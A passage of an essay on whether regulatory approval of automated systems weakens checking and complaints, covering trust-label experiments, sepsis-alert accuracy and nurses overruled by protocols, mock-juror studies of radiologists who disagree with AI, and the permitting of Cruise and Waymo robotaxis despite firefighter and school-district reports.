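Products without a label received about the same trust as those with a yellow one. Ordinary certificates have no red label, so a missing certificate could mean that the maker failed the assessment or never applied. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity by telling participants that a system had not received a certificate. People who also rated a certified system gave the uncertified one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who saw no certified system. If the same effect occurs in hospitals,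 certifying some machines could make complaints about the others easier to believe.

### The issuer's reputation

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems had no general effect on trust, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned issuers would be, because people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust whatever those institutions endorse.

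Other studies support the idea that the issuer matters. When Scharowski et al. asked who should award a label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, one interviewee wanted a central issuer so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". In *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people on AI in job interviews, how much a certificate affected perceived fairness depended heavily on whether people trusted the label. *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment on website seals with 757 participants, found that scepticism about the seal increased mistrust of the company behind the website.

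This may help explain why the MyJob labels did so well. In the third experiment, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. Few people would have had reason to doubt such an issuer.

The person who makes a complaint and the person who hears it may differ in how much they trust the issuer of an approval. A nurse who has watched a machine fail may have lost faith in its approval, while a manager who didn't see the failure still relies on it. The experiments on labels measured only what prospective users or applicants thought of a system. They did not test how a manager would judge someone else's complaint, the stage at which several warnings about the Therac-25 and Horizon failed.

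### Why trust, checking and complaints can change separately

Trust is an attitude, commonly defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important. De Almeida and colleagues use this definition. Vigilance is how closely a person watches a system and checks its output. Reliance means acting on the output, as when a doctor accepts an AI's prediction. Dissent, as before, covers every act that challenges the system, from a question to an official report.

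People can rely on something they do not trust. A nurse may doubt an infusion pump and still use it because the ward has no other. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) therefore treats trust and reliance as separate. An experiment also found a difference between the two. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people did tasks with help from an AI system. Those who were generally inclined to trust AI reported slightly more trust in this system (a correlation of 0.22), but that inclination did not correlate significantly with how much they relied on its advice.

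*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* describes research showing that operators monitor a system less actively as it becomes more reliable, and may then be less able to notice a failure. This would happen without any certificate, so an experiment on approval labels has to keep the system's performance the same for the groups with and without the label.

Less trust does not necessarily lead to more dissent. A pilot who distrusts an automatic system may switch it off on every flight and never mention it, which protects that pilot's passengers but not those on other pilots' flights. Another pilot may trust the same system highly and report a fault at once because faults are unusual. Someone who fears for their job may lose all trust in a machine and speak up even less, as some sub-postmasters did when they used their own money to cover shortfalls shown by Horizon.

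A simple model shows why it matters which of these behaviours a label changes. Let E be the number of errors a system makes, c the share of them that users check, n the share of checked errors that users recognise, and s the share of recognised errors that they report. Then:

Reports = E × c × n × s

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors. Users check 80% of them, recognise half of those and report half of what they recognise, which produces 200 reports. Reports will fall to 150 if approval lowers checking to 60%, but also if it leaves checking unchanged and lowers reporting from 50% to 37.5%. A regulator who counts reports cannot tell these situations apart, although they need different remedies. Requiring a second check would help in the first case but do almost nothing in the second, where users already recognise the errors and don't report them.

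The ratings in the label experiments cannot supply values for c, n or s. MyJob never rejected an applicant, and the smart fridges never ordered the wrong food, so participants had no output to check and no fault to report. In the Swiss survey, 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had a label, but they were predicting their own behaviour. Wischnewski and others later studied a system's performance alongside its certification in *Certified But Imperfect* (2026), but they looked at trust and reliance, and users who stop relying on a faulty system do not necessarily report it.

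Predictions about dissent can be badly wrong. In a 1966 experiment, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses on duty and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually a harmless placebo. All but one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse. The setting also matters. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug that nurses knew well and let them consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

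### An experiment with working nurses

A better test would be to observe nurses during a simulated shift in a training ward, which many hospitals already have. A computer system would recommend drug doses for several patients. The researchers would tell half the nurses that a regulator had approved the system, and the other half that its manufacturer and the hospital had tested it, which is the relevant comparison for the real cases. Both groups would see the same recommendations, and most would be correct so that the nurses had time to get used to the system.

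The researchers would then introduce two faults. The first would be a dose calculated from an outdated body weight, which a nurse could discover only by opening the patient's chart. The computer would record whether she opened it. The second would be an obvious error, such as a dose ten times too large for a familiar drug. For this fault, the researchers would record whether the nurse overrode the system and, separately, whether she reported the error.

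The experiment needs the obvious fault because everyone notices it, so the two groups remain comparable. Comparing reporting only among the nurses who found the hidden fault could hide a real fall in reporting. If approval reduces checking, the nurses who find that fault in an approved system will be unusually careful, and perhaps unusually willing to speak up.

Some correct recommendations should look odd, so that the researchers can also count mistaken objections. After a nurse objects, an actor playing a senior colleague could reply that nobody else has complained about the system. Horizon's helpline said this to sub-postmasters, and a surgeon said it to a woman with a mesh implant. The researchers would then record whether the nurse drops the objection, which a trust questionnaire cannot measure.

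Suppose half of nurses would report the obvious fault if the system had no regulatory approval, and 35% would if it did. The experiment would need about 170 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The researchers could also tell some nurses that managers review every override, to test whether approval reduces reporting more when dissent is risky. Detecting a change of another 15 percentage points in the effect of approval would take roughly four times as many nurses in total. A simulation would probably still understate the fear of dissenting, since nobody's real job would be at stake.

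The same design would suit airline pilots, who already train in simulators that can record their actions. Researchers would have to score a pilot's actions in flight separately from any report the pilot files afterwards, because a pilot who disconnects a faulty system has solved the immediate problem and may see little point in reporting it.

A second, cheaper experiment could test the people who receive complaints. Ward managers and hospital safety staff would read reports of a suspected fault that differ only in whether the machine is described as approved. They would estimate the chance that the machine was at fault and choose a response, such as withdrawing it, asking the manufacturer for its logs or closing the case. Some would also read that another hospital had reported a similar fault. Judging by the experience of the Therac-25's users, this information might influence their responses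 more than the approval does.

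## AI in hospitals: what it costs a nurse or doctor to disagree

AI software in American hospitals can get its authority from the FDA, which may have cleared or approved it as a medical device, or from the hospital, which may have adopted software the FDA never reviewed and told staff what to do when it raises an alarm. Either can give the software approved status, but only the FDA's review includes an outside judgement of whether it works. The power to discipline a nurse belongs to the hospital.

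### What the FDA reviews and what it leaves to hospitals

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The total a year earlier was 1,451. None of the listed devices uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The list leaves out much of the software that hospitals run, because the FDA regulates only some of the AI applications in health care, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

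Clinical decision support software gives a doctor or nurse information or advice about a patient. In 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA (2026) lists four conditions for this exemption in its current guidance. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as the laboratory results in a patient's record. Its advice must go to a health professional and must not replace that person's judgement. It must also let the professional review the basis for the advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

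Under the last condition, the software is exempt from FDA review partly because clinicians are free to disagree with it. A hospital can take that freedom away by requiring nurses to follow the software's advice even when they disagree. The legal test is based on the software's intended purpose, so a hospital's internal rule probably wouldn't make exempt software subject to FDA review.

In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on software that offers only one recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software fell outside the exemption from the agency's device rules, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This can cover a single risk score. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report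 that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size.

Urgency still counts against an exemption. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking and blood tests can escape enforcement, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA's reason is that it expects automation bias to grow when a clinician has no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency's only support for this is a 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers. Newer evidence is mixed. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make experts give up correct answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

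FDA regulates sepsis alarms. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it can kill within hours. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that software that searches a patient's records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff is one example of a medical device.

Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of research at Johns Hopkins University, became the first to obtain FDA clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, in a letter dated 30 April 2026. Hospitals had been using such software for years by then. MedCity News (2026) reports that many AI tools for detecting sepsis have operated without FDA review, as general decision support. Cleveland Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, had announced a wider rollout of Bayesian Health's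 system seven months before the clearance.

The FDA's clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis tool gave staff written limits to cite when they disagree with it. *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (FDA, 2026) reproduces the FDA's classification, which states that this type of device must not be the sole factor in deciding whether a patient has sepsis. The clearance also lists groups for whom nobody has validated the system, including children, women in labour and patients within 90 minutes of surgery. A nurse on a maternity ward who doubts an alert can point to that limit. If her hospital uses a tool that the FDA never reviewed, she has to rely on what the vendor or the hospital chooses to disclose.

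### How often a sepsis alert is wrong

Epic Systems sells electronic health records and had 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that scores each patient every 15 minutes, based on data in the record. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the system can alert a nurse or doctor. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, years before the FDA cleared any system for continuous sepsis monitoring.

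In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, catching only 33%. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff who wanted to act early would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

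Epic disputed the conclusions. It said the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but said it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients.

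A later study of 77,000 adults at the same university suggested that some of the model's information came from tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024). The model did little better than chance on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Such an alert can look like a second opinion even though it partly repeats the doctor's own suspicion. A nurse who disagrees then seems to be contradicting two independent judgements when there may have been only one.

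Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four American health systems. Its measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5, and the original model scored 0.63 in the 2021 test. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system.

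Most of the sepsis tool's alerts are still false, because sepsis is uncommon. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. One patient can trigger many alerts, so silencing repeats for eight hours can reduce the burden, but the remaining alerts will be no more accurate. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a nurse who changes hospitals can't assume that the same score means the same thing.

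The better second version has not fully replaced the first. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Even the newer results could overstate the software's accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics to a patient whose organs were failing. If a false alert leads a doctor to take those steps for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, the alert will be recorded as correct. Similarly, Horizon appeared more reliable than it was when sub-postmasters paid shortfalls that did not exist.

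In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment. Over 198,494 visits and stays, the model had an AUROC of 0.89 on the same definition of sepsis, which suggests that most of the improvement is real. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, staff would have needed to evaluate about nine patients for each one with sepsis.

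### Nurses who doubted the alert

With figures like these, a nurse who thinks an alert is false will usually be right, but that doesn't mean she should be able to cancel it alone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged patients have sepsis, a proportion within the range that Wong and colleagues found. An experienced nurse might correctly clear 80% of the 800 patients without sepsis and wrongly clear 15% of the 200 who have it. She would be right about 640 patients, more than 95% of those she cleared, but the 30 she wrongly cleared might wait longer for treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality.

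This is a good reason to have a doctor confirm the nurse's view if one is available quickly, but a much weaker reason to make her carry out the whole protocol in the meantime. Taking blood from a patient who turns out not to have sepsis usually does little harm, but some patients can't safely receive the large volume of fluid that sepsis protocols often require.

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at a Dignity Health hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told the Associated Press in March 2025 about a new patient whom the hospital's computer system had flagged for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately, but Hart discovered that the patient was on dialysis, so the extra fluid could be dangerous. He told the supervising nurse, who instructed him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient received a slow infusion instead only because a nearby doctor intervened.

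Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, gave the Wall Street Journal a similar account in 2023. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can affect white blood cell counts much as an infection does. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she faced discipline if she was wrong. She took the blood sample the protocol required, and the patient did not have sepsis. Beebe, who also represents her union at the hospital, complained that the algorithm did not explain its conclusion. Without an explanation, she could not show that it had not accounted for the leukaemia.

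Nobody in either account mentioned the FDA. Hart's supervisor relied on the protocol, and Beebe feared her employer. Hospitals also had reasons to insist on sepsis protocols before they had AI, since the federal government measures how consistently they deliver a standard set of sepsis treatments. Hart might have received the same instruction if a colleague or a simple checklist had flagged the patient. The software did, however, start the protocol before anyone had examined the patient properly, and it can do this for many patients a day.

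Two accounts can't show how common these conflicts are, and the survey evidence is only slightly better. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. It reported that 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Among those whose hospitals used software to measure how much care each patient needed, 69% said its results did not match their own assessments. The union was campaigning for limits on hospital AI, and it did not survey a random sample, so nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The figures also don't measure punishment, and nurses who disagreed with the software may have been free to act on their own assessments.

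Hospitals see these systems as a way to treat patients sooner. Cleveland Clinic (2025) cited research in which Bayesian's software caught 82% of sepsis cases, 5.7 hours earlier. In a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient visits and stays, sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the software's alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The researchers did not randomly assign which alerts staff would act on. Clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway, so the software's own effect may be smaller than 18%.

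The research Cleveland Clinic cited also reports that doctors confirmed about one alert in three. The hospital presented this as accurate detection, and by the standards of sepsis alerts it is. But if most alerts from a good system go unconfirmed, questioning one is an ordinary part of a nurse's job, and her employer has little reason to treat a mistaken objection as misconduct.

Some hospitals have built that questioning into their procedures. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where an alert on the nurse's screen prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the patient. Wong and colleagues also suggest using huddles, or a bedside check by a nurse, to separate real cases from false alarms. In a huddle, a nurse can explain her doubts without formally overriding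 the alert, and a doctor shares responsibility for the decision. That protects her even where no law covers clinicians who override AI.

None of this helps with patients whom the software fails to flag, who make up 40% of cases at a threshold that catches 60%. At the University of Michigan, a further 30% of patients with sepsis were not included in the test. They became ill within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. A nurse who has learned to wait for the alert may miss these patients.

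### What mock jurors think of a radiologist who overrules AI

Doctors can often dismiss an AI's finding without asking anyone, but they may have to defend the decision in court. Most malpractice claims settle privately or take years to resolve, so researchers have turned to mock juries. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist whom a patient was suing. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. In the brain case, the results were as follows:

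| What participants read | Share who held the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI detected the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI detected the bleed, and participants learned how often its positive results are wrong | 48.8% |

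Participants had some reason to be harsher when the AI had found the bleed, since the radiologist had received a specific warning and rejected it. How much blame this deserves depends on the AI's false discovery rate, the proportion of its positive findings that are wrong. Rejecting a warning is careless if the AI's warnings are nearly always correct, but may be reasonable if most of them are false. When participants learned the false discovery rate, the share who blamed the radiologist fell by 24 percentage points.

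Knowing how often sepsis alerts are wrong might help nurses and doctors who dismiss them. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. A hospital that measures this rate and tells its staff gives them evidence they can use if a patient sues or a manager questions their decision.

These experiments test the consequences of disagreeing with AI, but not the effect of approval, because they did not compare an AI that the FDA had cleared with one it had never reviewed. In every version where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, the AI was right. This makes sense for a study of lawsuits, because a radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm leaves no injured patient to sue. But the results can't show how people would judge disagreement in general.

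The legal incentive to agree with the AI may be fairly small. Suppose a radiologist orders a second scan whenever the expected legal cost of missing a bleed is greater than the trouble of ordering one, and every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. If she would order the scan at a 5% chance of bleeding when working without AI, she would order it at about 3.8% after the AI detected a bleed, because she would be more likely to lose in court if she missed it. If jurors would learn the AI's false discovery rate, her threshold would rise to about 5.7%. Real doctors may react more strongly, because a lawsuit is unpleasant even for those who win.

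Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, believes the pressure is already too great. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

The same team tested a possible remedy in a study published in Nature Health in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 people the brain case, in which the AI again detected the bleed that the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist looked at it both before and after seeing the result. An earlier version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of the 142 people who read about a single look (74.7%) sided with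 the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 who read about two (52.9%).

The radiologist made the same mistake and caused the same harm in both versions, so jurors seem to have given credit for the way the decision was made. The study can't establish whether they valued the second reading or the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The second explanation would be more useful to hospitals, because a radiologist might then be able to record a first impression and reconsider only the scans on which the AI disagrees. Reading every scan twice would use up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, which could strengthen or weaken either effect.

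### Patients prefer the more cautious opinion

Patients can also penalize clinicians for disagreeing with an AI, even when nobody yet knows who is right. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine they had had a scan for lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to read a report from a radiologist alone, from a radiologist and an AI that agreed, or from a radiologist who recommended either more or less testing than the AI. Participants did not learn whether they had cancer, so hindsight could not affect their answers as it could in the mock trials.

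Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist on a six-point scale. The average was 4.57 when no AI was involved and 4.63 when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, which was not a significant difference. It fell to 4.01 when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, a moderate drop that still left participants leaning towards agreement on average. They were also less willing to recommend that radiologist to family and friends. Even people who generally prefer to avoid medical treatment were not significantly more inclined to side with a radiologist who advised waiting when the AI advised an immediate test.

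A doctor can therefore disagree with AI by recommending more care without losing much of a patient's confidence. Hart and Beebe were in the harder position because both thought the patient needed less care than the protocol required.

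## Driverless cars: firefighters, police and schools after a permit is granted

Hart and Beebe doubted software that their own employers had told them to follow. The San Francisco firefighters who complained about driverless cars in 2023 were freer to speak. The cars belonged to two outside companies, Cruise (owned mainly by General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company), and the fire chief, the police and the city's transport agency all publicly supported the firefighters. If approval weakened complaints only by frightening people or making them doubt themselves, it should not have weakened the firefighters' complaints.

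### Who approves a driverless car

American manufacturers certify their own cars to federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but do not test how well software drives. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing cars without a human driver and for deploying them to the public. A deployment permit specifies the car's "operational design domain", meaning the roads, hours, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing firms such as Uber.

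By the summer of 2023, Cruise and Waymo already had driverless cars on the streets. The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) sets out what each company was allowed to do. Cruise could charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and give free ones anywhere in the city at any hour. Waymo could also give free driverless rides throughout the city, but could charge only if a safety driver was on board. Both wanted to charge for driverless rides across the whole city, day and night.

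### What the firefighters reported

A driverless car that meets something it can't handle often stops where it is and waits for a remote adviser to guide it or a technician to collect it. On a narrow street, the stopped car may block a fire engine. In early 2023, the city formally protested Cruise's request. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145*, the protest cited 92 unplanned stops reported in emergency calls between 29 May and 31 December 2022, a large majority of them by Cruise cars. It also described Cruise cars that had run over a fire hose or driven into an emergency scene.

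Firefighters first recorded such cases on an "Unusual Occurrence" form. By June 2023 there were so many that the department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" (Mission Local, 2023). In an earlier Mission Local article, one emergency worker said the companies had made every effort to be good partners, "but they do not have a good product".

On 7 August, three days before the vote, city officials presented their evidence to the commission. Their slides, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023), cited about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year. Cars had blocked engines on their way to emergencies, obstructed fire stations and narrowly missed or touched staff and equipment. The city knew of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began and thought this was probably a fraction of the total. It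 could not be sure because the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly.

Waymo replied that it had trained 2,500 emergency workers, more than 900 of them in San Francisco, and had a dedicated phone line for them. City officials answered that the training did not address the current problems. An officer directing traffic at a busy junction can't safely walk away to talk to a remote adviser about one car. The officials wanted the cars to respond to human directions at once and wanted a faster way to keep them out of the area around a fire.

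### Why the commission granted the permits

The commission approved both requests on 10 August by three votes to one, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, first wanted more information about how the cars interfered with emergency crews.

The commission relied mainly on its 2020 decision, which required a company to hold a DMV permit and submit a complete and reasonable plan for protecting passengers, but not to show that its cars had performed well. Staff ruled that the city's objections were not a proper protest because they rested on policy and would reopen the 2020 decision. The commission treated them as comments instead. It agreed that blocked fire crews were a hazard, but wrote that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change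 its conclusions.

The California Public Utilities Commission also cited the companies' safety records. Cruise had reported five collisions under its driverless permit since June 2022, none of which caused injuries. The commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) records that Waymo's cars had been in no injury collisions in California while driving without a safety driver. The city had calculated that both companies' cars were in injury collisions more often than the average human driver. The commission rejected this analysis because it covered only about 790,000 miles for Cruise and 1.9 million for Waymo, and because it compared city driving with a national average. In most of the collisions, another vehicle had hit the driverless car from behind.

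These criticisms were fair, but the shortage of miles weakened the companies' case too. American police record roughly one crash with injuries for every two million miles of driving. Suppose a fleet is twice as dangerous, with an average of one such crash per million miles. Its chance of driving a million miles without any is:

P(no injury crash) = e^(−1) ≈ 37%

A clean record over that distance is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is as safe as human drivers. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted for the permits, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the two. Collision counts also leave out delay, which was the firefighters' main complaint, even though a car that holds up a fire engine for five minutes may do serious harm without hitting anything.

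There were also good arguments for the permits. Organisations for blind and disabled people expected driverless taxis to give their members more independence. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and a toy charity run by San Francisco's firefighters supported Waymo. Both companies could have kept giving free rides at any hour without the permits, so refusing them would not have taken their cars off the streets.

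### How the DMV's approval limited the reports' effect

Unlike most of the people who dismissed complaints in the earlier cases, the California Public Utilities Commission cited a regulator's approval as its reason. San Francisco had asked it to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleets grow only in steps. The commission answered that the DMV had authority over the cars' technical ability to drive safely and had approved them for the whole city at all times, so it would not change those conditions or limit the number of cars.

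The companies had encouraged this reading. Cruise argued that its cars' technical performance was the DMV's responsibility and that traffic violations were the city's. Waymo told the commission that cities could deal with disruption through ordinary traffic enforcement. But California police could not ticket a car for a moving violation when there was no driver to name on the ticket. Firefighters who took their reports to the commission were thus directed to the DMV, which had already approved the cars, and to the city, which lacked the power to penalize them.

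Dividing the work between agencies is reasonable, and conflicting rules from two regulators for the same car could have made matters worse. But the commission described its own safety mandate as broad and kept the right to modify, suspend or revoke any permit it issued. In 2020 it chose not to set performance targets, and in 2023 it used that choice as a reason to give the firefighters' evidence little weight.

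The commission's objection to "anecdotes" also put the city in a difficult position, because the city couldn't calculate a rate from fifty reports without knowing how many trips the cars made and how often they stopped. The companies had that information, but much of what they gave the commission was confidential, and the commission did not require them to report unplanned stops. In May it had begun work on better reporting rules, partly in response to such complaints. It allowed the cars to expand while it was still working out what data to collect, although the city had wanted the data first.

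The permits shifted the burden of proof, although they did not silence anyone. The city had to show that the cars were unsafe, using evidence it mostly could not get, while the companies only had to meet the 2020 requirements. The commission's wish to encourage a new industry also influenced the result, and it might have been just as generous if it had been the only agency involved.

### Cruise's crash and the missing footage

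A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger went to hospital. The DMV, whose approval the commission had relied on, asked Cruise to take half its fleet off the streets. Cruise agreed to do so immediately, according to *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off* (Hetzner, 2023).

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

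Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Under the commission's rules, this also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers.

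A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging and did not point it out. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following month.

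The firefighters had described cars that behaved badly after something unusual happened, as the Cruise car did after it hit the woman. But most of their reports concerned obstruction, and a human driver caused the first impact, so the crash does not show that they had foreseen this particular failure. The suspension also shows how much a regulator depends on the company it approves. The DMV had the power that the commission disclaimed, but it could not judge the most important part of the crash until somebody told it that the car had moved again.

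Waymo kept its permits, and its later record supports the commission's optimism about the company. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, estimated in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars were in 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have been. A fleet with that record can still have a specific fault that endangers people.

### The school buses in Austin

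American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car in Georgia drove around one while students were getting off. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. It reasoned in its *PE25013 Open Resume* that similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. NHTSA treated a single well-documented event as a sign of others, whereas the California commission had set aside about 50 reports as anecdotes.

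The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas already had evidence of other incidents from the cameras on its buses. On 20 November its lawyer wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. The lawyer added that five of these incidents happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Community Impact (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

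An NHTSA official took up the request within four days. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Waymo refused to stop, and the district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

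In early December Waymo announced a recall. It covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of the recall record. A software recall does not have to take any car off the road, and Waymo had already installed the new version by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

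That claim is hard to check. School Transportation News reports that the district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or roughly 194 a week over a 36-week school year. Before the fix, Waymo's cars accounted for 1.5 a week, about 0.8% of the total. They were therefore worse than other drivers unless they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The district could not know that share, though Waymo could have estimated it from its own records. A software fault also differs from careless driving because every car in the fleet may repeat it until engineers fix it. The district's transport director said the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, where a driver may stop briefly and then carry on.

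The passes continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026, when the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The district again asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school times.

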